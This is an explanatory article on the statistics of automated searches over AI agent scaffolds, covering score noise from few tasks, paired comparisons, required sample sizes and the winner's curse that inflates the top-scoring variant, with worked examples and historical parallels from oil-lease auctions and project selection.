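# Selection bias and noise when agent variants are ranked on few tasks each

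## How agent designs are searched and scored

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act, which includes its prompts, memory, tools and the control logic that connects them. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this software the scaffold in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, while many other researchers call it the harness. Engineers can improve an agent by retraining the model or by changing only the scaffold, which is usually faster and easier to undo. Automated agent search changes only the scaffold. A program writes many versions, tries each on some tasks, and keeps the ones that do well.

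Searching over scaffolds can produce large gains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, used such a search to raise the success rate of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model. Smaller gains are harder to trust. Testing agents is expensive, so each version gets few tests, and luck accounts for much of the difference between versions' results. The version with the best result, which the search keeps, therefore owes some of its lead to luck.

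### The search loop

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) point out that systems that search over prompts, tools, workflows or whole programs all propose a change, measure the changed version on a limited number of tasks, and keep the change if that version scores better than the one it would replace.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a well-known search over coding agents, which edit software repositories to satisfy bug reports or feature requests. Each cycle of the search starts by picking an existing agent as the parent. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and writes a feature request for one general improvement. The parent then carries out that request on its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent attempts benchmark tasks, and private tests mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.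 If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, the store of all usable agents so far.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 such cycles on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. The resulting edits were ordinary engineering changes. One let the agent view part of a file by line number instead of the whole file, and another had it make several attempts at a task and let a model choose among them. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%.

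A variant is any version that a search produces, and the proposer is whatever writes new variants. In the search just described, the parent is its own proposer. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair et al., 2026) instead uses a separate coding agent that can read the code, results and logs of every earlier variant. In the paper's most demanding setting, the agent read a median of 82 files per iteration.

Test results determine which variants survive and influence which one the proposer edits next. When the budget runs out, they also determine which variant the search returns. A lucky result can lead to a worse choice at any of these points.

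### Three forms of search

The simplest search keeps one variant at a time, the incumbent, and replaces it only when a new variant beats it. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran such a search for eight days on an agent that does machine-learning research tasks. The proposer wrote 99 rewrites, seven of which beat the incumbent at the time, and the incumbent's average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. In Hu and Tang's version, the proposer writes four rewrites of the incumbent at once, and the best-scoring one replaces the incumbent if it scores higher. A search with one incumbent is easy to follow, but mistakes are hard to undo. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one noisy comparison can install a worse variant, and every later rewrite then starts from it.

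A population or archive search keeps many variants available and picks parents from among them. Zhang and colleagues pick each parent with a probability proportional to the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + children),

where "children" counts the working variants that already descend directly from it. The first factor favours high scorers and the second favours neglected ones. Of two variants without children, one with a score of 50% is nearly twice as likely to become a parent as one with 40%, and about ten times as likely as one with 20%. No variant's chance falls to zero. Lee and colleagues set no such rule and leave the proposer free to build on any earlier variant. The search in *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) likewise keeps every fully tested design, weak ones included, so that a later proposal can go back to it.

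In a tree search the proposer may also return to any earlier variant, and the search uses the variants' ancestry to decide which one to edit next. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, for instance, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) choose a variant by how well it and its descendants have done. *HarnessFlow* (2026) applies Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, in which each new variant's result also updates the scores of its ancestors. Archive and tree searches overlap. Every variant in the archive of Zhang and colleagues has one parent, so that archive is also a tree, but their selection rule takes account of how many children a variant has and not of how those children scored.

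How a search chooses which variant to edit seems to matter. On SWE-bench, the archive search of Zhang and colleagues reached 50.0%. A version that always edited the highest-scoring variant reached 39.7%, and one that always edited the latest working variant, better or not, reached 23.0%. The same tasks guided the searches and produced these scores, so luck has probably raised all three somewhat. On the cheaper Polyglot benchmark, three runs of the archive search had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. If SWE-bench runs vary about as much, luck is unlikely to explain the archive search's leads of about 10 and 27 points.

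### Why each variant gets few task runs

A task run is one attempt by one variant at one task, and it counts as a success or a failure. In a run on a software task, the agent reads a repository, edits files, executes commands and calls the language model many times. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 60 SWE-bench runs with a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $350, or nearly $6 each. One complete search took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, even though it dropped broken variants after ten tasks.

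Testing agents is still expensive with newer models, partly because researchers now give them harder tasks. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), where agents look for bugs in interactive software, Grok 4.6 takes 12 minutes and costs $6.41 per task on average, and Qwen 3.8 Flash takes 102 minutes. But prices vary a great deal with the task and the model. Zhang and colleagues spent about $5 in total on sixty Polyglot runs with o3-mini.

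Srikanth and colleagues found that testing a candidate costs far more than proposing it, so they used an expensive model for proposing and a cheaper one for testing. Lee and colleagues call evaluation the main computational bottleneck. Because variants are cheaper to write than to test, searches tend to generate many variants and run each only a few times. The budget for 60 runs on each of 80 variants would also cover 4,800 runs of a single variant, which would measure its success rate quite precisely but leave no other variants to choose from.

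### Success rates, scores and sets of tasks

A variant's true success rate is the share of tasks it would solve over unlimited runs on tasks of the kind that matter. Liu and colleagues write it as

U(a) = E[r(a, τ)],

where a is the variant, τ is a task that comes at random from the distribution of interest, r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and E stands for the average. They call this quantity expected utility. Two kinds of chance go into the average. One is which tasks happen to come up. The other is what the language model happens to do, since the same variant can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

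A variant's score in a search is the number of task runs it passed divided by the number it made. The score estimates the variant's true success rate, which nobody observes directly. A variant that passes 27 of 60 runs scores 45%, but its true success rate could easily be 40% or 50%.

A variant's true success rate depends on the choice of tasks, since an agent that does well on Python bug reports may do less well on C++ exercises. If the tasks that matter differ from the ones tested, even a perfect measurement would leave the variant's success rate on them unknown.

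The search set consists of the tasks whose results decide which variants the search keeps or returns. Held-out tasks play no part in creating or choosing variants. The term "search set" comes from Lee and colleagues, whose proposer never receives results from the held-out test. Most systems reuse one search set in every generation, which Hu and Tang describe as common practice.

Data that helps decide which agent variants survive a search is not held-out, even if the agents never see it. In the eight-day search by Srikanth and colleagues, the agents were graded on private data they never saw, but those grades decided which rewrites survived, so the data belonged to the search set. Srikanth and colleagues recognise this and do not base their claim of general improvement on the grades. They ran the resulting agents on four other benchmarks that had no influence on the search.

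### An example with 80 variants

In an invented example roughly the size of the Darwin Gödel Machine search, a search produces 80 variants and has a budget of 4,800 task runs, or 60 per variant if it divides them evenly. At $350 for every 60 runs, the total is $28,000. At 12 minutes per run, doing them one after another would take 40 days.

The true success rates of the 80 variants average 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds lie between 35% and 45%, and the best of the 80 will typically be near 52%. Over 60 runs, a variant at 40% passes 24 on average and a variant at 52% passes about 31, a difference of about seven runs.

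In real searches, later variants inherit the code of earlier ones and tend to share their strengths and faults. The example leaves this out by treating the 80 variants as a finished batch.

### Three separate questions

Suppose this search returns the variant with the highest score, which passed 36 of its 60 runs, or 60%. Suppose also that its true success rate is 47%, and that one of the other 79 variants has a true success rate of 52%.

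The returned variant solves 47% of tasks, 7 points more than the average variant, so the search was of some use. However, it missed a better variant that solves 5 points more, and the reported score for the returned variant is 13 points too high.

Fixing one of these faults may not fix the others. Running the returned variant on a thousand fresh tasks would replace the 60% with a figure close to 47%, but the search would still have returned that variant instead of the better one. Hu and Tang found a similar pattern in real loops. Fresh tasks removed the average bias from the reported improvement, but the stricter rules they tried for accepting changes did not produce better final variants than keeping whichever variant scored higher.

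Whether the search missed a better agent is the hardest of the three questions to settle in practice, because the answer depends on good estimates for variants the search did not return. Srikanth and colleagues partly addressed this by testing both the final incumbent (rewrite 85) and an earlier one (rewrite 47) on their four outside benchmarks. The final incumbent was clearly ahead on one, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests, with 1,790 points against 1,713. On the other three, the gaps were small enough to be noise. They did not run these tests on any of the 92 rejected proposals, so a better agent may have been among them.

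## How noisy a score from a few tasks is

In the example with 80 variants, the search returned one that passed 60% of its runs, although its true success rate was 47%. Chance alone can produce such a gap, and a short calculation gives its typical size.

### The noise in one score

Suppose that n tasks come at random from the tasks that matter, each independently of the others, and that a variant with true success rate p attempts each task once. Each result is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent results add up, and dividing the number of passes by n to get a score divides the variance by n². The score therefore has variance

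n × p(1 − p) / n² = p(1 − p) / n.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a score and the true success rate. At p = 0.4, it is 15.5 percentage points for 10 tasks, 6.3 for 60 and 3.5 for 200. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, recommends printing the standard error beside every score.

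With 10 tasks, a variant whose true success rate is 40% scores 20% or lower about one time in six, and 60% or higher about as often. Scores from 60 tasks are less noisy, but in the example the noise in each score still had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, more than the 5-point standard deviation of the 80 variants' true success rates. If one variant has a true success rate of 45%, another has 40%, and each attempts its own 60 tasks, the worse one scores at least as high about a third of the time. With 10 tasks each, that happens about half the time. If the variant that scored 60% has a true success rate of 47%, it had about a 3% chance of passing 36 or more of its 60 tasks. Such a score is unlikely for any one variant, but more likely to appear somewhere among the 80 that the search tested.

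Researchers often turn a standard error into a 95% interval by going 1.96 standard errors above and below the score, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this works badly with fewer than a few hundred tasks and usually makes the interval too narrow. In the worst case, such as when a variant fails all of 10 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Yet a variant with a true success rate of 20% fails all 10 about one time in nine. The Wilson interval, an older formula that is more accurate for small samples, runs from 0% to 28% for the same result.

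### Tasks that resemble one another

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related ones. An agent that handles one project's code badly will probably fail to fix several of that project's bugs. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect using the published results of 129 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench. Across repeated random draws of 40 tasks, the scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, which rose to 9.0 points when the 40 tasks came from only two repositories, 20 from each.

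The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tasks from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. With m = 20 and Qiu's estimate of 0.037 for ρ, the design effect is 1.7, which raises the standard error by about 30%. The measured rise was 25%, and it made the 40 tasks worth only about 26 random ones. Other benchmarks have much stronger groupings. On a set of school mathematics problems made from templates, 100 problems from 10 templates gave a standard deviation of 9.2 points, against 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates.

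On SWE-bench Verified, much of the repository effect came from some repositories having harder tasks than others. Reweighting the results to match the benchmark's mix of easy and hard tasks reduced the standard deviation to about 5.5 points, however many repositories the tasks came from. The same correction could be used with a small search set if earlier results show which tasks are hard.

### Luck in the tasks and luck in the runs

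Miller separates the two kinds of luck in a score, which tasks come up and how each run goes, with a standard result from probability theory. Write p_i for the variant's success rate on task i, meaning the share of unlimited attempts at that one task that would succeed. The average of p_i over all the tasks that matter is p, and

variance of the score = Var(p_i) / n + (average of p_i(1 − p_i)) / n.

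The first term is the variance from which tasks were sampled, and the second is the variance from random differences between runs on the same task. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) equals p(1 − p) − Var(p_i), so the two terms add up to p(1 − p)/n, as before.

Most searches test every variant on the same list of tasks. Scoring a variant again on that list repeats the luck of the runs but leaves the tasks as they were, so the scores vary only by

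[p(1 − p) − Var(p_i)] / n.

If a variant has a 40% chance of solving each task, Var(p_i) is zero and all the noise in its score appears as differences between repeated runs. If it always solves 40% of the tasks that matter and never solves the rest, rerunning the same tasks gives the same score every time. That score can still be wrong, because a random list of 60 tasks may contain 30 that it solves instead of the expected 24.

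Real agents fall between these extremes. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use the intraclass correlation to describe where an agent falls. This is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, which for pass/fail results is Var(p_i) divided by p(1 − p). Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a coding agent built on the small model Gemma 4 E4B eight times on each of 128 tasks. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so the other 35 tasks produced all the variation between repeats. That variation made up 34% of the binomial variance p(1 − p). Rerunning the same tasks to estimate the noise would have missed the other two-thirds, which came from differences between tasks.

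Wang (2025) says in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this mistake is common. It does no harm when the listed tasks are the only ones that matter, as in a driving theory test with published questions. But people usually search for agents that will work on a wider range of tasks than the ones tested.

Whether a change counts as an improvement can depend on which of the two kinds of luck a test allows for. Nguyen compared a modified agent with the original on the 128 tasks, with four runs per task. The modified agent passed 118 of its 512 runs, and the original passed 97. This lead of 4.1 points is 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from the luck of the runs, so the modified agent is very probably better on those tasks. But the tasks came from only 19 repositories. In a test that allowed for the choice of repositories, the probability of so large a gain by chance was 4%. This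 was above the 2.5% limit Nguyen had set in advance, so Nguyen recorded the improvement as unconfirmed.

### What repeated runs can reduce

Running each task K times and averaging the results changes the variance of the score to

[Var(p_i) + (average of p_i(1 − p_i)) / K] / n.

Running each task more than once shrinks only the second term. Miller works through a case in which success rates on individual tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs per task cut the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

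When new tasks are available, using a fixed number of runs on them reduces noise more than repeating the same tasks. Suppose that p = 0.4 and that luck in the choice of tasks and luck in the runs contribute equally to the variance. Sixty runs on 60 different tasks then give a standard error of 6.3 points, three runs on each of 20 tasks give 8.9, and six runs on each of 10 tasks give 11.8. Luck in the runs alone would give a standard error of 4.5 points under all three plans, so repeating each plan on its own tasks would make them look equally precise.

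Repeating each task is useful when the task list is short and hard to extend. It also helps more when comparing two similar variants than when measuring one.

### Comparing two variants on the same tasks

A search mostly has to identify the better of two variants. If each variant attempts its own set of tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two scores' variances, so the difference is noisier than either score. Giving both variants the same tasks removes part of this noise, because an easy set then raises both scores.

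On a shared task, the difference between the two results is 1 if only the first variant passes, −1 if only the second passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail. A task that one variant passes and the other fails is discordant. Let q be the share of discordant tasks and d the true difference in success rates. The square of the difference is 1 on a discordant task and 0 on any other, so its average is q. The variance on one task is therefore q − d², and over n independent tasks the measured difference has variance

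(q − d²) / n.

Hu and Tang use this formula for the comparison between a candidate and its incumbent. Only discordant tasks contribute to the measured difference.

Suppose a candidate passes 27 of 60 tasks and the incumbent passes 21. Both pass 18 of the tasks and both fail 30. The candidate alone passes 9 and the incumbent alone passes 3. Only these 12 tasks provide evidence about which is better. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.6. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give a standard error of 8.9.

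For two variants that both have a true success rate of 40%, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Tasks per variant | One score | Difference, separate tasks | Difference, same tasks (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 14.1 |
| 60 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 600 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Pairing helps more when q is smaller. If two variants each had a 40% success rate and their results were independent, they would disagree on 48% of tasks and pairing would gain nothing. Even two copies of the same variant can disagree, because their runs can turn out differently. They disagree on task i with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), which comes to about 11% of tasks for Nguyen's agent.

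A variance of 0.2 seems realistic for a search. In Hu and Tang's experiments, where a model rewrote an instruction, the variance on one task was between about 0.03 and 0.2. Wang compared many pairs of models and agents of similar ability and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.24 when p is 40%.

Wang also found that in paired comparisons, random variation between runs usually adds more noise than the choice of tasks. Models of similar ability tend to do badly on the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty mostly cancel out. Variation between runs does not cancel out, but averaging over repeated runs reduces it. Without pairing, two typical models with success rates near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test. Pairing lowers this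 to 8 points, and pairing with many runs per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The effect was even stronger when Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from the runs. A variant and its parent share a model and most of their code, so comparing them is probably more like this case than like comparing two unrelated models.

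### How many tasks a 5-point difference takes

The number of tasks needed to detect a true difference δ follows from the variance v of the difference on one task. By Miller's formula it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ².

The 1.96 gives the test a 5% chance of declaring two equal variants different. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ (80% power).

If two variants have true success rates of 40% and 45% and run on separate tasks, v = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.4875, and the formula gives about 1,500 tasks for each variant. If they run on the same tasks and disagree on 20% of them (q = 0.2), v = 0.2 − 0.05² = 0.1975, and about 620 tasks are enough. If they disagree on only 10%, about 300 are enough.

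The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments cost nearly $6 a run. At that price, 620 runs for each of two variants cost about $7,200. Giving all 80 variants in the example 620 runs each would take 49,600 runs, about ten times the whole budget. The budget allows 60 tasks per variant. With that many tasks, a shared task list and q = 0.2, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 points, but only about a one-in-seven chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

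More runs per task help here too, but they take more compute. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

A search can still benefit from weaker evidence, because it only has to choose the better variant more often than the worse one. On 60 shared tasks with q = 0.2, a variant that is truly 5 points better scores higher about three times in four.

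### Noise measured on agent benchmarks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies by chance from run to run. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two sampling settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Each combination's best score was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than its worst. One combination averaged 23.9%, with scores ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%.

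The standard deviations of these scores were between 0.7 and 1.8 points. The simple binomial formula gives 1.7 to 2.2 points for 500 tasks at the agents' success rates, and every combination fell below its own binomial value. The formula for a fixed list of tasks predicts this because it excludes the differences between tasks. Results on many tasks still varied between attempts. DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so its results were mixed on 37% of tasks.

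Searches use far fewer tasks. With 60 tasks and the same mix of difficulty, the standard deviations would be about 2.9 times as large, or between 2 and 5 points. With 10 tasks, they would be between 5 and 13 points. These figures don't include the variation that comes from which tasks are chosen.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the model's temperature (which controls how randomly it picks each word) to zero did not reduce the standard deviation for any of their agents, and for some it rose. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences between runs, and these can grow in an agent. In two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) were identical. The wording then diverged slightly, and one run searched a single file while the other searched a whole directory. The first put its patch in the wrong place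 and failed, and the second solved the task.

Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview's success rate in the simpler scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature even where it makes answers repeatable. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time may become one that it always gets right or always gets wrong. Random variation between runs then becomes variation between tasks, which repeating the same tasks cannot reduce.

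In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured the noise for agents produced by automated searches, using newer models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi-K3. They scored each agent 8 or 16 times on the same held-out tasks. The standard deviation was between 1.0 and 3.7 points on three benchmarks: 67 household tasks in a text-based simulation, 281 spreadsheet tasks, and 148 questions about US Treasury documents. It reached 4.5 points on 53 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line. These figures again cover only the variation between repeated runs of one agent, not the differences between whole searches that start from the same agent.

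Scores are noisier within a search because they come from fewer tasks. In some of Zeng and colleagues' Terminal-Bench searches, variants were selected based on one run on each of 18 tasks. The median noise on the 53 test tasks was 3.5 to 4.0 points, depending on the model, which corresponds to 6 or 7 points on 18 tasks of similar difficulty.

Some of the noise comes from the test environment. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench adjusted the time, memory and processing power allowed for each task, and its makers report that fewer timeouts and errors have made the measurements less noisy.

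### Where the noise nearly vanishes

Scores vary less from run to run when an agent solves nearly all of the tasks or nearly none, though an agent that solves nearly all of them has little room to improve. In the household simulation, Zeng and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3.7 points for an agent that solved about 67% of the tasks, and 1.0 point for another agent with the same model that solved 98.5%.

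Noise can also be very low when a search evolves a program that solves the task directly, instead of an agent that calls a language model on every attempt. The language model writes the program, but the program then runs without it. A deterministic program gives the same result every time on the same input, so each p_i is either 0 or 1 and the score does not vary between runs. Retesting the program also takes little compute. Zeng and colleagues list fast code for graphics processors, abstract puzzles and Atari games as areas where such searches have made steady gains.

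Luck in which tasks were sampled still matters if the program has to work on new inputs. A program that solves 12 of 20 sample puzzles will score 60% every time on those puzzles, but as an estimate of its score on all such puzzles, that 60% has a standard error of about 11 points. Both kinds of luck disappear only when the search is for a solution to one fixed problem and that solution can be scored exactly.

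## Why the top-scoring variant is overrated

If a variant were tested repeatedly on fresh tasks, its scores would average out to its true success rate, so the score of a variant picked in advance is an unbiased estimate of that rate. But a search reports the highest of many scores, and luck helps decide which variant gets it. The highest score is therefore too high on average, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

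### Eighty equal variants

The effect is easiest to see when all the variants are equally good. Suppose all 80 variants in the running example have a true success rate of 40%, and each attempts its own 10 tasks. Each variant has a 1.2% chance of passing eight or more, so the chance that none does is 0.9877^80, or about 37%. In the other 63% of searches, at least one variant scores 80% or higher, at least twice its true success rate. The expected top score is about 78%.

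With 60 tasks each, the expected top score is about 55%, or 33 passes instead of 24. That surplus of about 9 passes is larger than the surplus of about 4 with 10 tasks, but it is a smaller share of the test. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026), a study of public leaderboards for language models, shows that the inflation among equally good competitors shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

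The inflation also grows with the number of variants compared. If K equally good variants have independent, normally distributed scores, the top score is on average k(K) standard errors above their shared true success rate, where k(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants (K) | k(K) | Expected top score, all truly at 40%, 60 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
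| 2 | 0.56 | 43.6% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 46.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 49.7% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 52.9% |
| 80 | 2.43 | 55.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 60.5% |

The first few extra variants add the most to the inflation. A common shortcut, k(K) ≈ √(2 ln K), works only for very large K. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates instead of 1.03. For 80 variants it gives 2.96 instead of 2.43, which would overstate the inflation by about a fifth.

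Picking the higher score can overrate a model even when there are only two entries. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes on pairs of answers. The researchers entered the model Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling the site that the entries were identical. One copy was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was smaller than the margin of error on either rating. A developer who could publish only the higher rating would make the model look better without changing it.

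Luck distorts the rest of the ranking too. The lowest of the 80 scores is about as far below 40% as the highest is above it. Xu and colleagues call the whole pattern rank-induced bias. Because of it, a search that discards its lowest scorers also discards some variants that were merely unlucky.

### Why the bias is upward

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved that the bias arises for any set of options with unbiased estimates. Applied to a search, their argument compares two variants: the winner, which has the highest score, and the best variant, which has the highest true success rate. These may or may not be the same variant. Either way,

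winner's score − winner's true rate
≥ winner's score − best variant's true rate
≥ best variant's score − best variant's true rate.

The first step holds because no variant has a higher true rate than the best one, and the second because no variant has a higher score than the winner. The last line is the error in the best variant's score, which averages zero because which variant is best was fixed before testing. The winner's inflation is never smaller than that error, so its average cannot be negative.

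The proof does not assume normal distributions, equal numbers of tasks per variant or independent noise. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that explains the proof, adds that the average bias is positive unless the best option is certain to get the highest estimate.

To show how large the bias can be, Smith and Winkler took three options with the same true value and gave their estimates independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the highest estimate was 0.85 standard deviations too high. For three equally good variants tested on 60 tasks each, that is about 5 percentage points.

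They then moved the true values apart and measured how quickly the bias faded. The published figures were wrong because of an error in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them with considerably larger ones:

| Distance between neighbouring true values | Bias as first published | Corrected bias | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
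| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The distances and biases are in standard deviations of the estimates. The wrong figures still circulate. For example, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the original table.

The correction matters for agent searches because variants are often about one standard error apart. For example, three variants with true success rates of 34%, 40% and 46% are spaced roughly that far apart when each is tested on 60 tasks. For these variants, the correction raises the implied inflation of the winner's score from 1.4 points to 3.4 points.

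At that distance the best option wins 73% of the time, but the winning estimate is too high by more than half a standard deviation. The best option is more likely to win when its own error is positive, so its score tends to be inflated even when it is correctly chosen.

### Oil leases and investment projects

People in other fields had described the effect before Smith and Winkler gave it a new name. Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three Atlantic Richfield engineers who tried in 1971 to explain why oil companies were earning so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico.

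Companies bought these rights in sealed auctions, and each relied on its own experts to estimate how much oil a tract held. Even if the estimates were right on average, the company with the most optimistic experts tended to bid the most and win. The estimates could differ widely. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan tracts, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) quotes the engineers' conclusion that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize", and derives it from a formal model. All the bidders are estimating the value of the same tract, so such an auction resembles the example in which all 80 variants have the same true success rate.

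In 1974 Brown described a case closer to an ordinary agent search, in which a firm considers many investment projects and adopts only a few. According to Thaler's summary, the adopted projects will tend to earn less than forecast, even if the forecasts are unbiased across all the projects considered. Managers seem to have noticed the disappointment without identifying selection as a cause. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, cites a survey of financial officers at large American firms, 80% of whom thought revenue forecasts for proposed projects were too high. Over a third attributed this to deliberate exaggeration, and about as many to inexperience. Selection would make the adopted projects disappoint even if every forecaster were honest and skilled.

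In 1984, Harrison and March extended the idea to decisions in general and called it postdecision surprise. Thaler illustrates it with a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better the person it hires will be, and the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations.

### How much of the lead is real

The same thing happens in an agent search, and a formula gives the size of both effects. Suppose that the true success rates of K variants follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that each score contains independent noise with standard deviation e. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), and the top score lies on average

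k(K) × √(s² + e²)

above the mean. Only a fraction of that lead is real. The fraction is

h = s² / (s² + e²),

the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between variants.

A variant's distance from the mean is the sum of a true difference and some luck. On average, these contribute in proportion to their variances, so a variant that scores x points above the mean has an expected true success rate h × x points above it, where h is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from true differences. Rasmusen uses the same formula for investment projects. Hu and Tang, who write the fraction as h², note that geneticists call this relation the breeder's equation. Breeders use it to predict how much of the advantage of selected parents will appear in their offspring.

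In the running example, s is 5 points and e is 6.3 points, so the scores have a standard deviation of 8.04 points. The expected top score is 40 + 2.43 × 8.04, or about 59.5%, which is 19.5 points above the mean. Since h = 25 / 64.7 = 0.39, only about 7.6 of those points are real, and the winner's expected true success rate is about 47.6%. The best of the 80 variants typically has a true success rate of 40 + 2.43 × 5, or about 52%. The winner's score is about 12 points too high, and the search returns a variant about 4.5 points worse than the best one it produced.

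More tasks per variant reduce both losses:

| Tasks per variant | h | Expected top score | Winner's expected true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 79.3% | 43.7% |
| 60 | 0.39 | 59.5% | 47.6% |
| 200 | 0.68 | 54.7% | 50.0% |
| 600 | 0.86 | 53.1% | 51.3% |

With 10 tasks each, a search over 80 variants returns one that scores nearly 80% but is on average less than 4 points better than a variant picked at random. Going from 60 tasks to 240 would cut the inflation from 12 points to 4. That is more than the halving Xu and colleagues predict for equally good competitors, because with more tasks the ranking also depends more on real differences.

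Adding variants leaves h unchanged, so the real and lucky parts of the winner's lead grow in proportion. With 4 variants from the same distribution and 60 tasks each, the expected top score is 48.3% and the winner's expected true success rate is 43.2%. With 1,000 variants, these become 66.0% and 50.1%. The larger search returns a better agent, but the gap between its score and its true success rate grows from 5 points to 16.

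Real success rates may not follow a bell curve. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a few rewritten instructions failed catastrophically. Such failures increase s and therefore h, but they do little to separate the good candidates. The formula that assumes a normal distribution therefore made the winners' leads look more reliable than they were. Its predictions of the real fraction were off by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.034 for a calculation that used the actual distribution of effects.

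### When the highest score is still the best choice

A search can choose well even when the winner's score is inflated. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the estimate is wrong but the decision itself may be sound. According to Rasmusen, the decision is sound if the true values all come from one distribution and the errors from another, and both distributions are symmetric with a single peak, because a higher estimate then always means a higher expected true value.

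If every variant has had the same number of task runs and nothing else is known about them, the highest scorer is the best choice. In the running example, its expected true success rate of 47.6% is far below its score, but every other variant's expected rate is even lower. Moving all the scores toward the average by the same proportion would correct the winner's score without changing the ranking.

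The inflation remains after averaging the results of many such choices. Gelman considers someone who picks the better-looking of two options in each of several situations and averages the estimates for the chosen options. The errors do not cancel, because each choice favours the option with the luckier estimate.

An agent system that sends each category of task to the variant that scored higher in that category would also be overrated. Suppose two variants both have a true success rate of 40% in all six categories of a benchmark, with 10 tasks in each category. Picking the better scorer in each category would produce a combined score of about 49% on average, and picking the better overall scorer for all 60 tasks would produce about 44%, although both systems have a true success rate of 40%.

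### When the choice itself goes wrong

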